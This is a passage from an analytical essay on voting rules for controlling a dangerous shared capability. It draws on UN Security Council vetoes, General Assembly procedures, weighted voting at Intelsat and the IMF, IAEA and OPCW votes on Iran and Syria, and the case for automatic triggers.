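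The veto has therefore served whichever great power expected to be outvoted, which is what an owner wants from a protection against capture. But the pattern does not show whether the majority was trying to abuse the Council or was right. The drafts on South Africa were meant to punish the country for apartheid and an illegal occupation. The three governments argued that punishment would be counterproductive, and they also had strong economic ties with South Africa.

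### Drafts never tabled, and drafts tabled to fail

The number of vetoes understates the veto's effect, because a permanent member can often block or weaken a draft just by threatening to vote no. The sponsors may then drop the draft or remove most of its substance. Diplomats call this a pocket veto. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities. It can't say how many such threats there have been, because written records exist only for circulated drafts, and sponsors seldom circulate drafts they expect to fail. It proposes that a research institute interview Council members and keep a systematic record.

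In April 2026, the threat of a veto weakened a Security Council draft before it reached a vote. During the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February, Bahrain and other Gulf states wanted the Council's support for protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Their first version would have authorised military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. According to Ada Derana's *Russia and China veto UN Security Council vote on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the sponsors then removed Chapter VII but kept an authorisation for "all defensive means necessary". The last version only encouraged states to coordinate their defensive efforts. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. Veto statistics include the two vetoes of this mild draft but not the stronger versions that the sponsors had already dropped.

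Counting all resolutions equally is also misleading. Many of the 2,815 only renew a mission or a sanctions panel for another year, while permanent members tend to use vetoes on the wars that matter most to them. A Council that passed thirty routine renewals but failed to act on one major war would still have a high ratio.

Other features of the count also exaggerate the Council's paralysis. When three members veto a draft, the total rises by three, although the Council has lost only one decision. Sixty of the 320 vetoes up to April 2026 concerned applications for UN membership, and some applicants were vetoed more than once. The veto list in Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* shows the Soviet Union blocking Japan in 1952 and 1955, before Japan joined in 1956. Even the basic figures are somewhat uncertain, since the *Overview* attributes 51 membership vetoes to the Soviet Union,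 whereas Security Council Report counts 37.

Some governments also put a draft to the vote to make an opponent veto it. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, another page on the handbook's website, describes members accusing each other of forcing votes on drafts that had no chance. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from a "tactical struggle" and a wish to make the opponent look bad. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but governments do behave this way. Russia and China had urged the United States not to hold the September 2026 vote on experts to monitor sanctions on Iran. The American delegate said afterwards that their vetoes had not surprised her government, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). A veto of this kind does the Council little harm, because the sponsors had already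 given up on getting a decision.

According to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), a negative vote by a permanent member counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. If a permanent member's friends keep a draft below nine votes, the member does not need its veto, and the draft does not appear in the paper's table of vetoes.

Since the errors run in both directions and nobody can measure the pocket veto, individual cases are a better guide than the totals.

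### Korea, 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out of the Security Council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat, three months after the Communists proclaimed a new state in Beijing. He was still absent when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. The Council met that day and called on North Korea to withdraw. On 27 June, in Resolution 83, it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The resolution passed with seven votes, the minimum required. Yugoslavia voted against it, and Egypt and India did not vote. On 7 July the Council asked states sending troops to put them under an American commander.

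The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, and the Council could take no further decisions against North Korea. In September he vetoed an American draft that condemned North Korea for continuing to defy the UN. On 30 November he vetoed a draft that called on China to withdraw its forces from Korea.

Critics of the veto can point out that the Council acted within two days when nobody was there to block it. The Soviet government called the resolutions illegal because it had not agreed to them, and it never boycotted the Council for so long again. Designers of a decision rule should therefore specify whether an absent owner counts as voting no.

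The later course of the war supports the case for a veto. On 7 October 1950, as American forces under the UN flag were advancing into the North, the General Assembly, in which no state has a veto, recommended steps to ensure stability throughout Korea and create a single government. Chinese troops entered the war later that month, so within four months of the June vote a force that the Council had approved without Soviet consent was fighting the army of a great power. Soviet pilots soon joined in secretly. This is close to what the sponsors of the veto had feared. The voting rule does not deserve all the blame, though. President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships to support South Korea before the Council adopted Resolution 83, and he would probably have fought without it.

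### Suez and Hungary, 1956

The Soviet return led Western governments to look for a way around the veto. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 377, Uniting for Peace. The resolution lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. These measures can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council can refer a question to the Assembly by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply, and the Assembly can then meet within twenty-four hours. Its recommendations need a two-thirds majority, and states are free to ignore them.

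The first emergency session under this procedure was directed against Britain and France, which had both supported the procedure. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret plan with the two countries, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day the United States proposed a Council resolution calling on Israel to withdraw and on other states not to use force. Britain and France vetoed it, and then a similar Soviet draft. On 31 October Yugoslavia proposed an emergency session of the Assembly. Britain and France voted against the proposal, but seven members voted for it, which was enough to call the session.

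On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to five. Over the next five days it created a UN force to supervise the ceasefire, which allowed Britain and France to say that others were taking over their job. Their troops landed in Egypt on 5 November. Britain accepted a ceasefire the next day, and the last British and French troops left before the end of December.

The Assembly, which has no veto, had no such success in Hungary the same week. On 4 November Soviet forces attacked Budapest to put down an uprising, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on the attack. The Council used the same procedure to call another emergency session, and the Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw, but Soviet forces stayed.

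The difference was American pressure. Britain faced a run on the pound, and the United States would not support the loan it needed from the International Monetary Fund until it agreed to leave Egypt. Nobody had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union. The Assembly gave governments a quick way to state what most of them wanted and gave Britain and France a respectable way to withdraw, but it could not apply that kind of pressure itself.

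Governments have used the procedure sparingly. Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council, with none between 1982 and February 2022, and five cases in which the Assembly invoked it on its own. The Assembly has made only one recommendation on the use of force under the procedure, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea. Lawyers still disagree about whether the recommendation added anything to what the Council had already approved.

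### Iraq, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. It imposed sanctions four days later. On 29 November, in Resolution 678, it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and had expelled Iraq from Kuwait by the end of February.

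The Soviet Union had armed Iraq for years and could have vetoed the resolution, but it voted yes because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West more than he wanted to protect Saddam Hussein. A council in which five states hold vetoes can evidently authorise a large war against an aggressor when none of the five values the aggressor enough to defend it. The Council authorised force 119 days after the invasion. The coalition needed much of that time to move its troops to Saudi Arabia anyway, so waiting for the vote may not have delayed it by many weeks.

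The resolution had no end date. In February the Soviet government tried to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal that would have avoided a ground war, but the United States went ahead with its attack. To recall the coalition, the Soviet Union would have needed a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed.

### Permissions that run out

Inspectors usually work under mandates that expire. In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea, with a mandate that lasted about a year at a time. The panel reported on weapons deals, smuggled oil and cyber theft, and by early 2024 it was also investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine.

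On 28 March 2024 the Security Council voted on whether to renew the mandate of the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia, which had wanted a time limit on the sanctions themselves, vetoed the renewal. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April.

The sanctions stayed in force because the Council had adopted them without an expiry date. Russia could not lift them, since the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed any attempt. But the monitors' mandate did expire, so Russia could end their work by vetoing its renewal. An expiry date on a monitoring body lets a government with a veto shut down inspectors who may be investigating it.

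Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. It can publish evidence, but it lacks the UN's standing, and neither Russia nor China takes part. States may now do the same for Iran, whose sanctions returned in 2025 through the mechanism in Resolution 2231. In September 2026, eleven Security Council members supported the Iran panel, two abstained, and Russia and China voted against it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). NDTV mentions a separate team of states as a possible replacement.

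A peacekeeping mission ended in a similar way weeks later. On 30 October 2026 the Council considered two drafts on Western Sahara, where the UN had kept a mission for 35 years. The American draft supported Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the mission the following April. Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft would have extended the mission for a year, but it received three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. The United States did not need its veto because the draft fell short of nine votes (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mandate expired the next day, although neither draft would have ended the mission so soon. The veto was only half the reason, since most of the elected members also declined to support a simple extension.

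### How practice changed the rule

Article 27(3) seems to require a yes vote from every permanent member. If the Council had applied it literally, China's abstention would have defeated the authorisation against Iraq. But from its first years, the Council treated a resolution as adopted when a permanent member abstained and enough others voted in favour.

South Africa challenged this practice in the case that led to the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion. In July 1970 the Council had asked the Court what legal consequences followed from South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained on it. The judges disagreed, finding that the Council's presidents and its members, particularly the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution.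 The practice had continued after the Charter amendment of 1965, and UN members had generally accepted it.

The arithmetic used for the five invented owners also shows how much abstention matters on the Council. Suppose each of the fifteen members independently recognises a real threat with probability 0.8. If all five permanent members must vote yes, the Council acts on a real threat 33% of the time. If a permanent member that fails to recognise the threat is instead equally likely to abstain or vote no, each one blocks the decision only 10% of the time, and the Council acts on about 59% of real threats. Wrongful use stays very rare, because nine members still have to vote in favour. Abstention lets a government keep its distance from a decision without preventing it, which is useful when owners are doubtful but not opposed.

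The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on its peaceful settlement, but this kind of abstention has almost disappeared. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and a scholar's count of sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina obeyed the rule in 1960, in the dispute over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann, but compliance has been extremely rare since. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member raised the rule when explaining its vote. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. Informal practice has made the veto more tolerable and also let a restriction on it lapse, in both cases because this suited the permanent members.

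Voluntary promises have had a similar limit. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that permanent members give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. 107 states support the proposal, and 130 support a parallel code of conduct. France and Britain back the code, but neither has cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither initiative.

### Making a veto public

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 by consensus, after an effort led by Liechtenstein. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto. The state that cast it may speak first but has no duty to explain itself, although every vetoing state had chosen to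 speak in the debates up to the end of 2025.

The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution. Security Council Report thinks they saw it as a way to draw attention to Russia's veto over Ukraine with little downside for themselves, because Britain and France no longer use their vetoes and the Assembly already debated most of the subjects on which the United States uses its own.

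In its study of March 2026, Security Council Report concludes that the debates have improved transparency but have "not curtailed the use of the veto". The Library's list supports this. Leaving aside amendments, permanent members vetoed nine drafts in the four years before the resolution and eighteen in the four years after it, including the Hormuz draft. The increase makes a strong deterrent effect unlikely, but it does not prove that the debates are useless. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza left the Council far more divided, and there might have been still more vetoes without the debates.

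Some delegates think the attention helps in smaller ways. Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of aid deliveries across Syria's border on 8 July 2022, and the Council agreed on a shorter one four days later. Denmark told the Assembly that pressure from the ten elected members may have contributed to the agreement. The evidence for this is thin. In the North Korean case, the Assembly debated Russia's veto on 11 April 2024, nineteen days before the expert panel was due to close, but the panel still closed on schedule.

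Khalilur Rahman, the General Assembly's president, opened the debate on the Iran panel on 1 October 2026 by saying that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* reports that he called another debate, on Western Sahara, for 10 November. The mandate of the mission there had expired by then.

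### Wars that did not happen

The record supports the charge that the Security Council is paralysed, but only in some cases. The Council has adopted thousands of resolutions and authorised large wars, but it rarely acts against a permanent member or a state that a permanent member is determined to protect. The Council's founders meant to limit action against permanent members. Protection for other states is harder to defend, because vetoes have shielded the governments of Syria and Israel, which are not owners of the system.

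Counting vetoes cannot show whether the veto has prevented wars. The permanent members have avoided an open, declared war with one another since 1945, but they have also had nuclear weapons for most of that time, and each has good reasons to avoid such a war whatever the voting rule. The veto also did not stop them from using force without the Council's approval. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorization, which Russia, and possibly China, would have vetoed.

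Few of the vetoed drafts seem likely to have led to a clash between great powers. The draft that Russia vetoed the day after it invaded Ukraine would have deplored the invasion, as the General Assembly did a week later, but it didn't order anyone to fight. At the Hormuz vote, China's delegate, Fu Cong, argued that the fighting was likely to escalate and that adopting the draft would have "very serious consequences", according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). But the final text merely encouraged naval escorts, which states could organise without it. If the veto prevented anything dangerous there, it was probably the first version, which would have authorised force and never came to a vote.

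Both sides face this difficulty, because a government that wanted the Council to order force against a nuclear power would know that the draft would fail and would not table it. Critics think the veto does more harm than the statistics suggest because such drafts are missing from the record, but its defenders would have to look among the same missing drafts for the wars it prevented.

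## The case for majority voting, and the evidence on capture

In November 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN inquiry into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. A few weeks earlier the inquiry had blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for releasing sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Seven months later the subject came before the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that oversees the treaty banning these weapons. Each OPCW member state has one vote, none has a veto, and important decisions need two thirds of the votes cast. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Russia would have needed 36 votes to block the decision.

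A single state with a veto can stop an investigation of itself or a friendly state. Under majority rule, it needs enough other states to join it in a blocking minority, which is hard when the evidence is bad for it.

Unanimity also lets every owner demand payment for its vote. At a summit in December 2023, Hungary blocked €50 billion of European Union aid to Ukraine, which needed the agreement of all 27 members. The day before, the European Commission had released about €10 billion that it had been withholding from Hungary. The Commission said Hungary had qualified for the money by reforming its courts, but many members of the European Parliament suspected a bargain. Under a rule such as 3 of 5, an owner that asks too much risks losing the deal to another owner that asks for less.

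Unanimity does not always protect weak states either. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade required unanimity to change its basic rules, and some members resisted new commitments. As Forethought recounts, the major trading powers bypassed them by withdrawing from the agreement and founding the World Trade Organization. Members that wanted to keep their trading terms with those powers had to join it.

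Majority voting should also be faster, because fewer governments have to agree. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, distinguish decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement, from exploitation costs, which are the harm a majority can do to the states it outvotes. Raising the voting threshold increases decision costs and reduces exploitation costs. A survey of about 1,000 delegates to some fifty organisations, summarised by Forethought, provides some evidence on decision costs. Delegates rated their organisation worse at solving problems if it decided by consensus. These ratings are opinions, though, and organisations with harder problems may be more likely to insist on consensus.

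Posner and Sykes think that every major voting system handles this trade-off badly. They propose quadratic voting, in which the price of votes rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. A state that cares a lot can then outvote several that care a little. They concede that the idea may be too new or unusual for any organisation to adopt soon. It also looks like a poor way to decide on punishment, since the violator will usually care most.

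### When states obey a vote they have lost

A majority vote achieves little if the losers ignore it. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) work out when governments will obey a majority vote that nothing outside the organisation can enforce.

In their model, n members face a series of proposals for joint action. An action works only if all of them take part, and each then receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a member L if it favours the action and H if it opposes it, where L is less than B and H is more. Nobody knows in advance which side it will be on. If a court or an army could enforce the result, the best rule would be to act whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost. That happens when the number of yes votes reaches

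k = n(H − B)/(H − L), rounded up.

Suppose that for the five owners B is 10, L is 5 and H is 15. An owner that favours an action gains 5 from it, and an owner that opposes it loses 5. The formula gives 2.5, so the best rule is 3 of 5.

Without enforcement, an outvoted owner can save itself 5 by refusing to take part. The others then stop cooperating with it, and it loses what future decisions would have brought. It obeys only if

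H − B ≤ U(k) × δ/(1 − δ),

where U(k) is the average gain per owner from each decision. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value an owner places today on a benefit that will arrive at the next decision. It is higher for stable governments and for organisations that decide things often. If each owner is equally likely to favour or oppose any action, independently of the rest, the figures are:

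| Rule | Average gain per owner | Loss to an outvoted owner that obeys | Lowest δ at which it will obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.63 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.16 | none, because nobody is outvoted | any |

Majority rule is worth six times as much as unanimity here, but only to owners that care enough about the future. If their discount factor δ is below 0.84, the best rule they will obey is unanimity, which never requires an owner to act against its own interest. Maggi and Morelli conclude that this is why unanimity is so common among states, which seldom have anyone above them to enforce a vote. A compromise such as 4 of 5 makes things worse, because it makes membership less valuable without reducing what an outvoted owner gains by defecting.

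Higher stakes also favour unanimity. If an outvoted owner would on rare occasions lose 50 instead of 5, it would then obey only with a δ of about 0.98. Maggi and Morelli show that an organisation facing both kinds of issue may do best with majority rule for minor ones and unanimity for sensitive ones, as in the European Union. Like-minded states can more easily sustain majority rule, because their membership is worth more to them and they have more to lose by defying a vote. Compensating the losers also helps sustain it, although states can refuse to pay, and a member might vote no just to get compensation.

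Some of the model's predictions fit the record. It implies that security organisations and smaller organisations should lean towards unanimity. Security organisations do, and Forethought reports the same pattern for smaller ones. A simpler explanation for the security organisations would be that governments hate being outvoted on security.

The model fits a dangerous capability less well in two respects. First, it requires every member to take part, whereas two or three owners could bomb a weapons plant without the rest. Maggi and Morelli consider partial participation in an extension and find that, if members are impatient, the best they can do is let those who voted yes go ahead alone, provided there are enough of them. Second, the extension assumes that members who stay out neither gain nor lose, as when Britain kept out of the euro, but owners that stay out of a military strike may still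 suffer the retaliation.

The model also assumes that today's losers expect to win their share of later votes. The Soviet Union, facing an American-led majority in 1946, did not expect this. Maggi and Morelli suspect, but do not prove, that the best rule may give a veto only to the states that would lose less than others from a break-up. The UN Charter does roughly this.

### Fifty-two votes out of a hundred

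The states most likely to be outvoted have reason to fear capture, and weighted voting can make capture easy. Suppose three states own a capability and hold votes in proportion to what each invested. If A has 52 votes and B and C have 24 each, A can win any simple-majority vote alone.

The Banzhaf index measures how much power such shares carry. An owner is critical to a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to pass a decision with that owner but not without it. An owner's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all owners.

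| Owners voting yes | Votes | Critical under simple majority | Critical under two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | A | coalition loses |
| A and B | 76 | A | A and B |
| A and C | 76 | A | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A | A |
| B and C | 48 | coalition loses | coalition loses |

Under a simple majority, A occupies all four critical positions, so it holds all the power even though B and C contributed 48% of the money. Under a two-thirds rule, A occupies three of the five critical positions, so its index is 60% and the others have 20% each. A now needs one partner to pass a decision, but it can still block any decision alone.

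Cutting A's share may not reduce its power. If A has 40 votes and the others have 30 each, B and C together hold 60, which is still short of two thirds, so the index remains 60, 20 and 20. A loses its power to block only when its share falls to one third or less. Under a simple majority, any two of the three could now pass a decision, and each would have a third of the power. A higher threshold protects small owners from a member with more than half the votes, but it can give a member with 40% a veto.

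The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but alliances make some coalitions more likely than others. If B depends on A for its defence and always votes with A, the two-thirds rule protects C no better than a simple majority.

Large shares tend to go to rich states. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) covers more than sixty international organisations. Druschke and Nievas calculate that a given amount of voting power in the International Monetary Fund costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to the size of their economies, and high-income countries hold 70% of the votes. They find evidence that large economies use such institutions to steer resources towards partners they prefer, but no such evidence for the United Nations. This is a mild form of capture, and it concerns loans, but it suggests that allotting votes by investment is risky for anything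 more dangerous.

Weaker states look for protection against decisions they cannot block, such as a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that those with majority or weighted voting included this right more often than those requiring unanimity. It is easier to grant in a development bank than in an arms-control body, where a violator could leave to escape the consequences.

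Another protection is to require several groups to agree. In the council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, important decisions need two thirds of the members and must not be defeated in any of four chambers, which represent mineral consumers, investors, exporters and developing states. According to Forethought, the United States had wanted weighted voting and stayed out, so the protection deprived the organisation of its most powerful potential member.

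Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, favour letting each member vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. A member that has doubts about a proposal can vote no without blocking it, and one that expects real harm can veto it. This rule makes good use of what members know while protecting minorities. But the result assumes that the group wants a change only if it leaves nobody worse off. That assumption doesn't hold for punishment, which is meant to leave the violator worse off and which the violator would veto.

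### Intelsat, where the largest owner gave up its majority

Intelsat, the communications satellite organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964, began with shares much like those of A, B and C. Members had votes in proportion to their international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which inflated the American figure. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, notes that the Europeans also gained more from weighted voting than most countries did, and that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model.

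Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share of the votes as 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. An initial share of about 61% would make them consistent.

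A simple majority would therefore have let the United States run Intelsat by itself. Instead, when the members could not agree unanimously, fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, too little to meet this requirement. After sixty days the requirement dropped to 8.5%, but only for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites. The Europeans could still have blocked the other decisions, but only by voting together, because they had about 30% of the votes and needed roughly 27%. Forethought mentions that Britain had insisted that European countries be free to vote separately. This protected British independence but also made it easier for the United States to win over one European government at a time.

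The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. Under a two-thirds rule, that share would still have let the United States block any decision. But the agreements let important decisions pass with either two thirds of the weighted vote or the support of all but three of the board's governors. To be sure of blocking a decision, the United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side. It also lost its hold on daily operations as COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system from the start, handed over to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

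Weighted voting worked well at Intelsat by most measures. The organisation reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. The United States held a majority and gave it up by agreement, although a pessimist about capture would have expected it to use that majority to stay in charge. It had promised in 1964 to renegotiate in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms, and it kept the promise. It had also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which an openly American system would have spoiled.

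But Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, so the voting rule was rarely tested. Lockwood Payton (2010) found that many organisations with formal voting rules usually decide by consensus, often because states that would lose a vote press for it. Intelsat's rule may still have mattered, since members knew who would win a vote. Intelsat was also an easy case. Its telephone satellites could not be used to destroy a city, its members were allies, and the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a small rival in 1971.

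### Iran and the atomic agency's Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a harder test. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. The budget and the choice of a Director General need two thirds, but most other decisions need only a majority of those voting. When inspectors report that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, which lets them check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, the Board decides whether to call this non-compliance. If it does, it must tell the Security Council. It has voted on Iran many times, and three of the votes matter most:

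| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | new finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |

Two members did not vote in June 2025. Abstentions do not count as votes, so with 22 members voting, 12 members, or about a third of the Board, could have passed the resolution.

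Iran called the findings political. Western governments drafted the resolutions, and in 2005 and 2006 the United States openly pressed others to support them. The complaint grew more serious in 2025, when Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote and Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. A few days later Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

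Supporters of the IAEA Board reply that it had not accused Iran of building a nuclear weapon. The 2025 resolution dealt with nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain since 2019. In 2005 the Board relied on inspectors' reports that Iran had hidden its enrichment work for eighteen years. The Board did not order an attack and had no power to. In 2006 it referred the matter to the Security Council, where Russia and China could have vetoed sanctions but voted for them that December.

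The Board therefore decides by majority what happened, while any state with a veto can block the Council's response. This is close to what Maggi and Morelli would recommend, because the lower voting threshold applies to the decision that harms the outvoted states less. The protection is incomplete, because a state that wants to act alone can cite the Board's finding without waiting for the Council.

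Majority voting did not make the Board especially fast, either. The inspectors had described Iran's main breaches by November 2003, but the Board took almost two years to call them non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran for much of that time, and the Board preferred to act by consensus.

### Capture, or a majority that was right

Syria and Russia made a similar complaint about the OPCW. In April 2020 its new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine three years earlier. Syria denied this and then missed a deadline to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. On 21 April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, a penalty no member had received before.

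Russia's best argument was that the majority in 2018 had used an ordinary vote to bypass a veto. A single no vote can defeat an amendment to the chemical weapons treaty, and Russia said that a power to assign blame amounted to an amendment. The other side pointed out that the treaty lets members consider any question within its scope and take steps to ensure compliance. Both readings are defensible, and the majority whose vote was in dispute also chose between them.

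These tallies cannot show whether a majority captured the body. If three of five owners vote to bomb a factory, the count is the same whether they believed the factory made weapons or simply wanted to bomb the country. Capture depends on why they voted as they did, which several kinds of evidence can help establish.

One form of capture is payment or pressure. India voted against Iran in 2005 and 2006, while it was negotiating a nuclear trade agreement with the United States. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that Congress would probably drop the agreement if India did not support the resolution. This is good evidence that India did not vote on the facts alone. But the resolutions would have passed comfortably without India, so the result was captured only if Washington had similar leverage over many other members.

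Unequal treatment of similar cases would also suggest capture. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Iran's defenders saw a double standard that favoured an American ally. But South Korea's experiments were far smaller than Iran's programme, and it cooperated once they came to light. The comparison weakens the claim that the Board applies one legal standard to everyone, but it doesn't show that the Board was wrong about Iran.

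Votes that cross the usual alliances are evidence against capture. At the IAEA, Russia and China abstained on Iran in September 2005 and voted against it the following February, though both had commercial reasons to protect it. Both opposed the June 2025 finding against Iran, so it lacks this kind of support. The OPCW's investigators have blamed the Islamic State for one attack, but this is limited evidence of independence because Western governments were also fighting the Islamic State. A finding against a Western ally would be stronger evidence.

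A long voting record would help show whether owners judge independently more than any single vote would. If each owner believes one false report in ten, and they judge independently, three given owners will all believe the same false report only once in a thousand. Three owners that repeatedly believe the same false reports are either voting as a bloc or relying on the same bad source. Checking this requires knowing which reports were false, and inspectors rarely find out soon. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks of June 2025, which made the Board's last finding harder to check.

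Syria is the exception, because its government fell in December 2024. The following March, the new foreign minister told the OPCW that Syria would destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme built under Bashar al-Assad. Assad had claimed to have given it all up in 2014, so the minister's statement supports the 2021 majority's charge that Syria had not declared everything. But a new government benefits from blaming the old one, so what inspectors find at the sites will be better evidence than the statement.

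## The case for automatic triggers, and how they have failed

The IAEA's Board took almost two years to vote on Iran's breaches, and governments spent much of that time bargaining. Supporters of automatic triggers want to remove this bargaining by settling the response in advance.

The main argument for automatic triggers is deterrence, and Baruch relied on it in 1946 when he called for swift and certain punishment. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a secret weapons plant and lose 30 if the five hypothetical owners bombed it. Under unanimity, honest owners would bomb a real plant 33% of the time, so the government expects to lose just under 10 and the plant is barely worth building. If the government wins over one owner, it expects to lose nothing. A 3-of-5 vote raises the expected loss to 28, but this falls to 15 if the government wins over two owners. If a sensor catches 80% of plants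 and launches the strike automatically, the expected loss is 24. The government cannot reduce that loss by lobbying the owners, though it can still try to fool the sensor.

Some dangers also leave no time for a meeting. A missile from a submarine near the coast can land in about ten minutes. In 1950 the Security Council took two days to recommend military help for South Korea, which was fast for the Council.

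States may also accept a trigger more readily than a vote because they sign it before they know whom it will affect. In July 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which included a mechanism for restoring sanctions on Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, praised its "reliable filters to resolve all disagreements", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Everybody knew the sanctions would fall on Iran, so the uncertainty was limited. But Russia was not yet using Iranian-designed drones in a war, and ten years later it would probably have vetoed the same text.

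### Sensors, complaints and reverse votes

Either an instrument reading or a complaint from one of the owners can set off a trigger. For example, sanctions might follow automatically if a seismometer records a nuclear test. The owners can add a reverse vote to either kind of trigger, so that the response goes ahead unless they vote to stop it. Some proposals for AI chips use a related default, in which permission to operate lapses unless somebody renews it.

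An automatic trigger can be set off by a sensor or by a complaint from one of the owners. A sensor can't favor an ally, but it may not be able to distinguish an attack from a similar-looking fault. An owner can weigh the evidence before complaining, but it can also complain in bad faith or keep quiet to protect an ally. A reverse vote lets the other owners reject a bad complaint.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines a complaint with a reverse vote. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if 31 members, three quarters of the total, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty and vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused take no part in the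 decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away.

The timetable is also tight. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Once they arrive, it must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours and let them in within 108 hours, although it may cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

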